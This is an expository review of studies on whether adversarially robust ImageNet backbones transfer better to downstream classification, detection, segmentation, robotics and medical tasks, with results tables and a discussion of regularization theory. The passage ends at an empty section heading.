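Salman and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and two versions of the ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each normally and also adversarially, with nine ℓ2 budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 5. The ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% with normal training, 74.8% at ε = 0.1 and 56.1% at ε = 5.

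They then reused these backbones on 12 datasets, including aircraft models, bird species, pet breeds, textures and scenes. The smallest dataset, of flowers, has 2,040 training photographs, and the largest, of food, has 75,750. They tested both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning.

For each dataset, they searched for the best combination of architecture, learning rate and ε. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is, so they ran the search with one set of random seeds and then measured the best combination over ten runs with different seeds. This corrects for a lucky training run but not for an ε that happens to suit the test images, and they describe no separate validation images. The table shows six of the 12 datasets.

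| Dataset | Fixed features: ordinary | Fixed features: robust | Full fine-tuning: ordinary | Full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

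With frozen features, the robust backbone did better on all 12 datasets, though textures, pets and flowers were near ties. Full fine-tuning shrank the differences. The robust backbone still led by three points on CIFAR-100, but on the other datasets its lead never exceeded 1.4 points, and on pets and flowers it was slightly behind. Fine-tuning evidently lets an ordinary network learn most of what it lacks. On aircraft, fine-tuning added more than 40 points for either kind of backbone, while robustness added less than six with frozen features and almost nothing after fine-tuning.

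### What happens as the budget grows

These results compare the best robust network with the best ordinary one, and the best ε differed widely between datasets. Salman and colleagues report that it was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the rest. Their appendix gives the accuracy at every ε, so the next table also shows what a practitioner would get from a ResNet-50 backbone that is robust to larger changes. The "best robust" column picks the highest of nine results after the fact, so it slightly overstates robust performance.

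| Dataset | Frozen: ordinary | Frozen: best robust (ε) | Frozen: ε = 5 | Fine-tuned: ordinary | Fine-tuned: ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (3) | 94.16% | 97.20% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% (3) | 78.20% | 85.02% | 86.43% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 41.83% (1) | 37.65% | 85.62% | 83.77% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 47.28% (0.5) | 36.32% | 90.97% | 89.28% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95% | 91.07% (1) | 84.35% | 93.42% | 89.97% |
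| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.21% | 82.51% (0.05) | 71.07% | 84.19% | 77.81% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.35% | 49.19% (0.1) | 30.95% | 73.38% | 71.05% |
| Textures | 68.14% | 70.21% (0.01) | 57.68% | 75.09% | 70.02% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.26% (0.1) | 83.85% | 96.65% | 94.20% |
| Food | 65.49% | 65.95% (0.05) | 55.77% | 87.57% | 86.82% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (0.03) | 76.69% | 93.49% | 88.13% |
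| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69% | 54.82% (0.01) | 46.84% | 62.24% | 58.40% |

At ε = 5, the frozen robust backbone is worse than the ordinary one on nine of the 12 datasets, by 14 points on pets and 17 on birds. The ε = 3 backbone is already worse on the same nine. Fine-tuning recovers part of the loss at ε = 5, narrowing the gap on pets to five points, but the robust network is still behind on every dataset except the two CIFARs. Robust backbones therefore transfer better when ε is well chosen, but someone who picks a strongly robust one for its security will usually lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

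The best budgets are often tiny. An ℓ2 budget of 0.01, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step out of 255. For the ResNet-50, budgets this small make little difference on most datasets. The larger gain on textures at ε = 0.01, where the score is 70.21%, is probably chance, because at ε = 0.03 the score is 67.52%, below that of the ordinary network.

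For the widest network, however, robust pretraining at ε = 0.01 raises CIFAR-100 accuracy with frozen features from 57.7% with ordinary training to 72.9%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changes. The network also gains about four points on food and eight on aircraft. In the appendix, it is the best robust network on all 12 datasets, so the headline figures depend heavily on it. The best ordinary network is usually narrower, and for aircraft it is the small ResNet-18.

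Invariance to changes this small seems unlikely to add 15 points. Salman and colleagues report training all their networks the same way, so an accidental difference in training isn't an obvious explanation either. Some later researchers have argued that adversarial training helps transfer by acting as a regularizer. Salman and colleagues pointed out that as they widened the ResNet-50, transfer accuracy levelled off or fell for ordinary networks but kept rising for robust ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper replied that four networks are too few to establish this, and that the wider ones are also more complex.

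### Accuracy and robustness as opposing effects

A network that is worse at ImageNet can be better at CIFAR-10, even though accuracy on the original task usually predicts transfer. To explain this, Salman and colleagues proposed that transfer improves with ImageNet accuracy when robustness is held fixed, and with robustness when accuracy is held fixed. Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, so it can help or hurt transfer.

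To test the first part, they trained six more architectures with ε fixed at 3, from the large DenseNet-161 down to small networks designed for phones. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1%. After full fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy, from 96.0% to 98.7%, and ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation, compared with 79% among ordinary versions of the same architectures. The old rule that better classifiers make better backbones therefore still holds for robust networks. The relationship isn't generally stronger for them, though. On four of the seven datasets reported, ImageNet accuracy explained less of the variation among the robust networks than among the ordinary ones. With only six networks, one poor result can also change these figures a lot, and one of the robust networks reached only 27% on flowers.

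The second part of the hypothesis is harder to test because networks with equal accuracy and different robustness also differ in other ways. The robust DenseNet-161 and the ordinary MobileNet-v2 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (66.1% and 65.3%), and the DenseNet transfers better on six of the seven datasets. But the DenseNet is also far larger, which could explain the advantage on its own.

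A practitioner choosing between the robust and ordinary versions of DenseNet-161 would get better results from the robust one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worse results on the other five datasets. On pets, the robust version scores 91.9%, compared with 94.6% for the ordinary one. The CIFAR results show that transfer performance depends on more than ImageNet accuracy, since the robust version does better there despite being 11 points worse on ImageNet. However, they don't establish that robustness helps more than it hurts on a typical dataset.

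### Fine detail and the size of the image

The two CIFARs do best with a much larger ε than the other datasets. Salman and colleagues' explanation was that the best ε depends on how fine the details are that separate the classes. Their extreme example is a task with one faint pixel on a black image, where a fainter pixel requires a smaller ε.

This argument is a heuristic, because adversarial training only requires the loss on ImageNet labels to stay low, and features can change without raising that loss. A ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 label scores as WR(x) + b, where R(x) has 2,048 entries and W is a matrix of weights. Any change v in the representation with Wv = 0 leaves every score the same, and such changes form a space of at least 1,048 dimensions. A perfectly robust classifier could record the pixel in that space without increasing its loss.

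The loss doesn't reward it for doing so, so the heuristic is still reasonable. But the argument has two other gaps. First, training enforces stability only around ImageNet photographs, and a black image with one faint pixel is nowhere near them. Second, the one-pixel task has no noise, so if the backbone shrinks the difference a thousandfold without erasing it, a linear classifier could in principle scale it back up. The argument predicts that fine distinctions become harder to learn from robust features, but not impossible.

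Salman and colleagues tested the idea using image resolution as a rough stand-in for fineness of detail. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so they had to enlarge them to fit the backbone. Enlarging an image to 256 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of about 64, so a difference of δ in one pixel becomes a difference with an ℓ2 norm of about 8δ. Small distinctions in the original therefore become large compared with the budget. If this is why CIFAR tolerates a large ε, other datasets should too after the same treatment. To check, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again, and repeated the transfer experiments. The table gives results for the frozen ResNet-50.

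| Dataset | Original images: ordinary | Original images: ε = 3 | Shrunken images: ordinary | Shrunken images: ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 42.73% | 59.79% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 40.34% | 13.16% | 24.19% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 15.87% | 28.59% |

The ε = 3 backbone did better than the ordinary one on all 12 shrunken datasets. On pets, it was eight points behind before shrinking and 15 points ahead afterward. The curves of accuracy against ε resembled those for CIFAR. With full fine-tuning, the gaps were again much smaller, and the ordinary network was slightly ahead on shrunken pets (82.3% to 81.9%).

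The prediction came true, but shrinking the photographs both removes fine detail and makes them blurry, unlike anything in ImageNet. The ordinary backbone lost 37 points on pets, while the robust one lost 13. Perhaps the robust backbone didn't rely on the missing detail, or perhaps blur degrades ordinary features but not robust ones. These explanations are related, but only the first is about how finely the classes differ. A NeurIPS reviewer called resolution a crude proxy and suggested a test on a dataset with fine-grained categories, such as iNaturalist's species.

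The original results hint that fine-grained categories aren't the main factor. The frozen ResNet-50 did slightly better with ε = 3 than with ordinary training at telling aircraft models apart, which is a fine-grained task, but seven points worse on Caltech-256, which contains broad object types. Image size separates the two CIFAR datasets from the others much more cleanly than label subtlety does. Robust backbones therefore look most promising for small, blurry or heavily compressed images, and least promising for sharp photographs.

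### When the new task has few labelled images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the amount of training data for the new task, using random subsets of 100 to 25,600 images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three robust ones, one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and two with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They tested transfer to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing). For each new task, they retrained either the final layer alone or the final layer plus the last one, three or nine blocks of the network. This retraining was not adversarial. Retraining three blocks worked best overall. They fine-tuned 14,400 networks, including repeats with different seeds.

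| Target images | SVHN: ordinary | SVHN: ℓ2, ε = 3 | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: ℓ2, ε = 3 | CIFAR-100: ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 400 | 37.3% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 21.7% | 19.8% |
| 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% | 45.6% | 40.8% |
| 6,400 | 82.6% | 90.5% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| 25,600 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 75.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 76.1% |

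With 400 house-number images from SVHN, the robust backbone was almost 25 points more accurate than the standard one. With the full set of 73,257 images, the lead shrank to less than one point. Pretraining no longer helped at that size, since a network trained from scratch reached 96.5%, better than either backbone. The robust networks also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given accuracy.

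In the last column, the most strongly robust network starts ahead of the ordinary one on CIFAR-100, but it falls behind somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 images and ends 2.4 points lower. This fits the model of strong and weak features, in which discarding features helps most when labels are scarce.

All six target datasets consist of images 28 or 32 pixels wide, which Utrera and colleagues enlarged. If the argument about resolution is right, robust backbones should do best on these datasets. They also tested Caltech-101, but only after shrinking the photographs to 32 pixels (83.7% for the robust network, 79.1% for the ordinary one) or filtering out their finest detail (85.3% and 80.7%). The study therefore gives strong evidence that robust backbones reduce the number of labeled examples needed for small images, but it doesn't test whether they do so for sharp photographs.

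In an earlier experiment, Ali Shafahi and colleagues found instead that a robust ImageNet network did worse than an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues pointed out that this network was trained with an ℓ∞ budget, and that their own ℓ2 network did better than an ordinary one. But the choice of norm can't fully explain the difference, because the ℓ∞ networks of Salman and colleagues also beat ordinary ones on both datasets, even with a budget of 8/255. The result probably also depends on how much of the network the researchers retrained and how they did it.

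Utrera and colleagues also looked for signs that the robust network learns more like people do. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they estimated which training image had most influenced the prediction. That image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary one. The two images often looked alike too. For one test image of a blue car, the robust network had relied most on another blue car, while the ordinary network had relied on a red truck. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of human-like features. However, they made the estimates after retraining the last three blocks of each network on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, so the result applies to the fine-tuned networks and not to the pretrained features alone.

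### Detection and segmentation

Object detection requires a box around every object, and segmentation requires a label for every pixel, so both might depend more on fine detail than classification, which requires only one label per image. Salman and colleagues built detection and segmentation systems on ResNet-50 backbones and reported that the best robust backbone beat the ordinary one on every task, but the differences were small. One NeurIPS reviewer put the detection gain on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, at 0.3 to 0.5 points of average precision, the usual detection score. Another noted that COCO results can vary by about 0.3 points when the same experiment is repeated. The published version averages four runs. An ordinary ResNet-50 from a different code release still scored 0.07 points higher than their best robust backbone, though the detection software's settings had been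 tuned for that ordinary model.

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fine-tuned four of the ResNet-50s released by Salman and colleagues, with ε = 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They trained each model for detection on COCO and for segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 kinds of labelled region. Scores on clean images fell as ε rose.

The two studies are compatible. Salman and colleagues asked whether any robust backbone beats the ordinary one, while Yamada and Otani compared robust backbones with each other. Both results follow if accuracy rises slightly at a small ε and then declines, as it also does in most of the classification curves.

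Yamada and Otani mainly studied damaged images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, and measured the fraction of its clean score that each system lost. On ImageNet, the ε = 0.1 network lost the smallest fraction of the four. After fine-tuning for detection or segmentation, the order reversed and it lost the largest. They concluded that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness carry over to new tasks.

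A smaller fractional loss is less of an advantage than it sounds, because a system with a low clean score has less to lose. In another of their experiments, adding image distortions to fine-tuning on COCO reduced the fractional loss from 22.3% to 21.2% but made the system less useful, since its score fell from 36.4 to 31.5 on clean images and from 28.3 to 24.8 on corrupted ones.

The same study suggests that changing the architecture can improve robustness more than robust pretraining does. With frozen backbones, noise lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's segmentation score by 49%. The scores of two ResNet-50s whose pretraining included distorted images fell by 18% and 20%, and that of a similarly sized Swin Transformer with ordinary pretraining fell by 14%. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the Swin Transformer retained the largest share of its score in both detection and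 segmentation. On CIFAR-10, neither of the ResNets pretrained with distorted images was more robust than the ordinary one after full fine-tuning.

### Robots trained to withstand attacks

The clearest example of harm outside standard benchmarks comes from robotics. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network uses camera images to recognize the gestures that switch the robot on and off. The researchers started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last few layers on 1,825 images. A second network turns laser distance readings into motor commands.

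The gesture network reached 98.4% clean validation accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 92.8% when it allowed changes of one brightness step per value, and to 71.9% when it allowed two, although people can't see changes that small. In seven test scenarios, such as bright sunlight or an operator in a surgical mask, the ordinary network and the one-step network each misread two gestures in a way that affected the robot, while the two-step network misread 18.

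The researchers wanted to guarantee that the laser network would never drive the robot forward into a nearby obstacle, and they enforced this at three levels of strictness. The ordinary network completed all seven driving scenarios, while the three networks with the guarantee completed five, four and none. But the ordinary network was also the only one that an attacker could make drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead.

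We can learn little about robust backbones from these experiments, because Lechner and colleagues imposed robustness while training on the robot's task. The gesture network started from an ordinary backbone, and with a budget of two steps it never learned to classify gestures under attack. It got only 32.5% of its attacked *training* images right, about as many as it would by guessing among three gestures. One plausible reason is that the frozen early layers were already sensitive to the attack and the few retrained layers couldn't undo that, so a robust backbone might have helped.

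In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models, trying larger networks, vision transformers and improved training methods. In simulated driving, most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, while no network adversarially trained with a large perturbation budget drove safely. Adversarial training, which is meant to make networks robust to tiny pixel changes, also made driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data.

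The gesture results were more encouraging for large models. The researchers collected 459 new images to imitate real use and this time retrained all the layers. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary training to 76.0% with a budget of two steps and 51.8% with eight. The largest transformer improved from 85.9% to 89.6% with two steps. With eight steps and a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, it scored 88.9%, and 89.7% on validation images under attack. The best ordinary network, a small transformer, still scored higher, at 94.1%, but the gap had narrowed to about five points. Lechner and colleagues judged that the loss still outweighed the benefit for robots.

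### Newer backbones and medical images

Since 2025, researchers have tested a wider range of backbones, often with the different goal of making the finished classifier robust. They therefore fine-tune adversarially, and the choice of backbone affects both clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) did this with two ordinary transformers on aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and Caltech objects, using ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Clean accuracy was far below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and training sometimes failed completely. This resembles what happened to the first gesture network, and it is a reason to start from a robust backbone if the final system has to resist attacks. The proposed remedy is to vary the budget during training instead of fixing it at the target value.

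*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the largest comparison so far, limits that advice. It adversarially fine-tuned 40 backbones on six small datasets and measured their accuracy on clean images, under three kinds of attack, and under common corruptions. Backbones with adversarial pretraining clearly did best when computing power was limited, meaning either five epochs of full fine-tuning or 50 epochs of training only the final layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, and adversarial pretraining had limited benefits for larger architectures.

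The comparison isn't quite even, because all five robust backbones were pretrained only on the standard ImageNet with 1,000 categories, while some of the backbones they were compared with were pretrained on a version with about 22,000. Part of the result may therefore come from the amount of data rather than the training method. Practitioners face the same uneven choice, though, because adversarial pretraining multiplies the computation needed for each update, and few people have done it on very large datasets. The study covers networks of 5 to 90 million weights, so its results may not hold for the much larger backbones now in use.

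*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers that adapt to a new task by reading a few labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining on a family of tasks, a deep enough network approaches the best possible accuracy under attack on new tasks from the same family, even if the examples it reads are clean. Ordinary pretraining doesn't achieve this with any amount of data. However, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even when data is unlimited. The classes in a Gaussian mixture overlap, as they do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, so here too it is unclear how closely real images match the setting studied.

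In medical imaging, the disturbances that matter are usually noise, motion and differences between machines, not deliberate attacks. Recent segmentation methods have gained robustness with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) adapts SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network, to degraded medical images. It scored 0.719 on degraded images, compared with 0.613 for SAM, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct region, and scored about the same as SAM on clean ones. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) compared five ways of fine-tuning two medical versions of SAM under 19 kinds of disturbance. It found a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness across the methods, but full fine-tuning had the highest clean accuracy and competitive robustness. Neither study used adversarial pretraining, so their results concern robustness in a broader sense, but they make it unlikely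 that dense tasks in general must lose clean accuracy to gain it.

Pathology shows both outcomes. Laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it with different machines, and backbones pick up these differences. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained seven pathology backbones to ignore them and tested the results on 16 datasets. The backbones also became harder to attack, although the training targeted stains and scanners. An attack did less damage than before to all seven backbones on nine datasets, and it did not do more damage to all seven on any dataset. Segmentation showed no consistent change.

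On one dataset, TCGA-uniform, all seven backbones got worse at classifying clean images. With a linear classifier, the loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points of F1, a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. With a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar images, the loss averaged 6.6 points. The retraining may have removed something about the tissue that these labels depend on. Stain and scanner may also have been correlated with the label in this dataset, because some hospitals contributed more cases of certain cancers. In that case, the earlier scores were too high, and the lower ones are closer to what the backbones would achieve in a new hospital.

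## Whether robustness or regularization explains better transfer

Robust pretraining at ε = 0.01 added 15 points on CIFAR-100 for the widest network that Salman and colleagues trained, although training against such small perturbations gives very little protection from attacks. Something other than robustness may therefore explain the gain. Adversarial training is also a kind of *regularization*, which here means anything in training that narrows the range of functions a network can learn, usually to keep it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a common example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) that regularization is the more basic explanation for better transfer, and that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

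### Equal transfer with unequal robustness

Xu and colleagues start their argument with a constructed case. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so in this case all inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface in that space. The *source* task (used for pretraining) and the *target* task (the downstream one) share these inputs but have different correct outputs. Performance on both tasks depends only on what the network computes on the surface, but an attacker can push an input off that surface.

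We can see this with images of two pixels. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real image, so the surface they lie on is a line. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 1,000(x₁ − x₂) give the same output for every real image, so they do equally well on any task. But with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, an attacker can change the first function by at most 0.01 and the second by up to about 14. Making the second function robust wouldn't improve its transfer.

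This proves that a network can be robust without transferring better, but not that this happens in trained networks. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so it must also change what a network computes on ordinary photographs. The most robust ResNet-50s transferred worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on nine of 12 datasets, which is better evidence that robustness isn't sufficient for better transfer in real networks.

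Xu and colleagues use the same setting to show what regularization does. They leave out fine-tuning, measure the loss as the average distance between the network's output and the correct output, and limit the average size of the network's output to c. For example, suppose the correct output is (1, 0) for every source input and (1, 1) for every target input. The best source network that meets this limit outputs (c, 0).

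| Limit c | Source loss | Target loss | Target loss minus source loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

They proved that the difference in the last column never grows as the limit tightens. Shrinking the output increases its distance from the correct source output, and its distance from the correct target output can't increase by more than that. But in this example, the network gets worse at both tasks even as the difference falls. If the correct target output were (−1, 0), the target loss would fall from 2 to 1, so regularization can also help.

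### A bound on the target loss

The general theory brings back the linear classifier that we retrain for each task. Let f be the frozen backbone, g a classifier on top of it, and L_S and L_T the average losses on the source and target tasks. The *relative transfer loss* is

τ = min over g of L_T(g ∘ f) − L_S(g_S ∘ f)

where g_S is the classifier from pretraining. Xu and colleagues then define a distance between the two tasks, which depends on the class F of feature extractors that the training method can produce:

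d_F = max over f in F of | min over g of L_S(g ∘ f) − min over g of L_T(g ∘ f) |

In words, we look for the feature extractor whose best source loss and best target loss differ the most. The main theorem follows almost directly:

min over g of L_T(g ∘ f) ≤ L_S(g_S ∘ f) + d_F

The backbone f belongs to F, so its best source and target losses differ by at most d_F. The source loss of g_S can't be lower than that of the best classifier.

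Stronger regularization makes F smaller. The distance is a maximum over the extractors in F, so it shrinks or stays the same. But the smaller F may no longer contain an extractor that does well on the source task, which raises the source loss. Suppose F contains only an extractor that returns the same vector for every image. If both tasks have ten equally common classes, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on each is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the distance is zero even though the network can only guess.

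Xu and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for any source task there is a target task whose loss reaches it. For other target tasks, the loss may be far below the bound, and lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the loss.

How regularization shrinks the class also matters. If the new classifier can use weights of any size, it can scale small features back up, so a penalty that only shrinks the features leaves the distance unchanged. To change the distance, regularization has to change which features the network learns, or the retraining has to be limited in a way that makes scale matter. Real retraining is often limited. For example, Xu and colleagues ran it for 40 passes through the data with weight decay.

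To connect adversarial training to the theory, they drew on a 2020 result by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann. Networks built from the usual ReLU units are linear within small regions of the input space. If the attacker can't leave such a region, then for an ℓ2 budget

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ = ε · max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of ‖J v‖

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. Penalizing the worst change an attacker can cause is then the same as penalizing a large Jacobian. The equivalence is most plausible for tiny budgets, but the penalty is also proportional to ε, so at ε = 0.01 it is 300 times weaker than at ε = 3. The 15-point gain on CIFAR-100 therefore remains surprising on this account too.

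The equation also shows that robustness and regularization overlap as explanations, because penalizing the Jacobian directly encourages stability under small changes. Xu and colleagues' experiments separated transfer from a narrower kind of robustness, the robust accuracy of the complete source classifier.

### Regularizing without an attacker

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for transfer to SVHN and on ImageNet for transfer to CIFAR-10, then retrained only the last layer on the target task. They measured robustness as accuracy on the source task under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The table shows the effect of strengthening each change to source training.

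| Change to source training | Relative transfer | Robust accuracy on source task |
|---|---|---|
| Larger last-layer weights | Rises | Falls |
| Jacobian penalty or weight decay on the feature extractor | Rises | Falls sharply when strong |
| Gaussian noise or fewer brightness levels | Rises | Rises a little, then falls |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging, or blurring (ImageNet only) | Rises | Falls |
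| Rotation or translation | No clear trend | No clear trend |

Increasing the last layer's weights indirectly regularizes the features, because smaller features can then produce the same scores. In those experiments, the correlation between robustness and relative transfer was about −0.9. The general pattern held with attacks from AutoAttack in place of PGD.

The failure of rotation and translation to improve relative transfer is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it very well. According to the theory, random changes to the images act as regularization if they are small and average out to no change. Rotating by a fixed angle or shifting in a fixed direction doesn't average out. Blurring doesn't either, yet it improved relative transfer, and Xu and colleagues count it as regularization in their conference slides. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the condition is sufficient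 but not necessary. Blurring may have helped simply because CIFAR-10 images are blurry when enlarged, in line with the effect of resolution that Salman and colleagues found.

### What relative transfer rewards

The experiments' main measure, relative transfer, is a network's target accuracy minus its source accuracy, less the same difference for an ordinary network. Suppose an ordinary network scores 95% on the source task and 50% on the target, and a regularized one scores 85% and 48%. The differences are −45 and −37 points, so relative transfer improves by eight points while target accuracy falls by two. The ordinary network is therefore the better backbone for the target task.

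Real backbones can differ much more in ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues' ε = 5 ResNet-50 was 19.7 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one. With frozen features, it was at most 17.4 points less accurate on any downstream dataset. The robust backbone therefore does better on the relative measure for all 12 datasets, although its actual accuracy is lower on nine.

The measure can also produce a negative correlation with robustness by itself. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same task, so a strong penalty that lowers source accuracy tends to lower robust accuracy too. The drop in source accuracy also raises relative transfer unless target accuracy falls as much. This may explain part of the pattern for Jacobian penalties and weight decay, since Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness with those methods to worse performance on the source task.

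Their appendix reports absolute target accuracy, which avoids this problem. Most of the methods, used alone, could beat ordinary training, and some beat adversarial training. With a strong Jacobian penalty, target accuracy fell because the network had become worse at the source task. These results support the claim that a backbone can transfer better without being more robust. They give weaker support to the claim that more regularization improves transfer, because increasing it stops helping beyond some strength.

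Robust features limit how much an attack can raise the loss on a new task, but they don't guarantee clean accuracy. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved that an attack can raise a linear classifier's loss by at most a constant times the size of the classifier's weights times the average distance the attack can move the representation, plus a small error term when the sample is finite. The bound limits only the difference between the losses with and without an attack, so both losses can still be high.

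Even this guarantee depends on the new images. When Nern and colleagues put linear classifiers on a robust ImageNet backbone, attacks raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.14 on a set of scene photographs, but by 4.14 on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Penalizing large weights in the classifiers reduced the last two increases to 3.57 and 7.3.

### When adversarial training finds the shared features

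Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, gave a more specific explanation. They analyzed a model with T source tasks, each with two classes, in which an input for task t is

x = y · B a_t + noise

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and a_t is a list of r numbers that sets the direction and strength of the signal in task t. The matrix B turns these r numbers into p pixel values, with r much smaller than p. All tasks, including the target task, share B. A learner that has found the r directions B uses needs to fit only r weights instead of p for the target task.

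For each source task, the learner fits a weight vector β of length at most 1 by minimizing the average of −y⟨β, x⟩. This vector points along m, the average of y · x over the training examples. The learner then collects the vectors from all T tasks and keeps the r directions that best account for them.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε adds ε‖β‖ to this loss. If β points along m, the loss becomes ‖β‖(ε − ‖m‖). When the signal is stronger than the attack (‖m‖ > ε), the best length is still 1. When the signal is weaker, the best length is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the loss.

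Dropping weak tasks helps because they give poor estimates. Suppose p = 1,000, each task has 100,000 examples, and the noise in each pixel has variance 1. The error in m then has length about √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1. This error tilts the estimated direction by about six degrees if a task's signal has length 1, but by only 0.6 degrees if the signal has length 10. Ordinary training gives all these directions equal weight, while adversarial training with ε = 5 keeps only the accurate ones. This improves the representation, provided that the strong tasks together cover all r directions. Average performance on the source tasks gets worse, however, because the classifiers for the weak tasks become useless.

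If all the tasks have equally strong signals, ordinary training is already close to the best possible and the attacker doesn't help. An ℓ∞ attacker helps when only a few pixels carry the signal in each task. It adds a term equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets the weights on uninformative pixels to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the part of the error bound that depends on p shrinks from √(p/nT) to √(s²/nT), where n is the number of examples per task and s is roughly the number of informative pixels. With p = 10,000, this part shrinks to a fifth of its former size if s = 20, but doesn't shrink at all if s = 100.

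In this model the attacker acts only as a penalty on the weights, so the proof is also an example of regularization improving transfer. Xu and colleagues make the same point. A learner could get the ℓ2 benefit without any attacks by measuring each task's signal and ignoring the weak tasks.

Deng and colleagues also used ImageNet as the source dataset. They pretrained either on 10% of the images alone or on all of them, labelling the other 90% with a first network's predictions. They used an ℓ2 budget of 1 for adversarial training and retrained only the last layer on the target.

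| Pretraining images | Target | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 73.0% | 82.8% |
| 10%, plus 90% with guessed labels | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 87.8% |
| 10% of ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| 10%, plus 90% with guessed labels | CIFAR-100 | 58.4% | 69.5% |

Adding the extra images hardly changes the gain from adversarial training, so the two methods seem to help in different ways. However, these experiments don't vary the strength or sparsity of the signal, so they show that the gain exists but don't test the proposed reason for it.

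### Less usable information, better transfer

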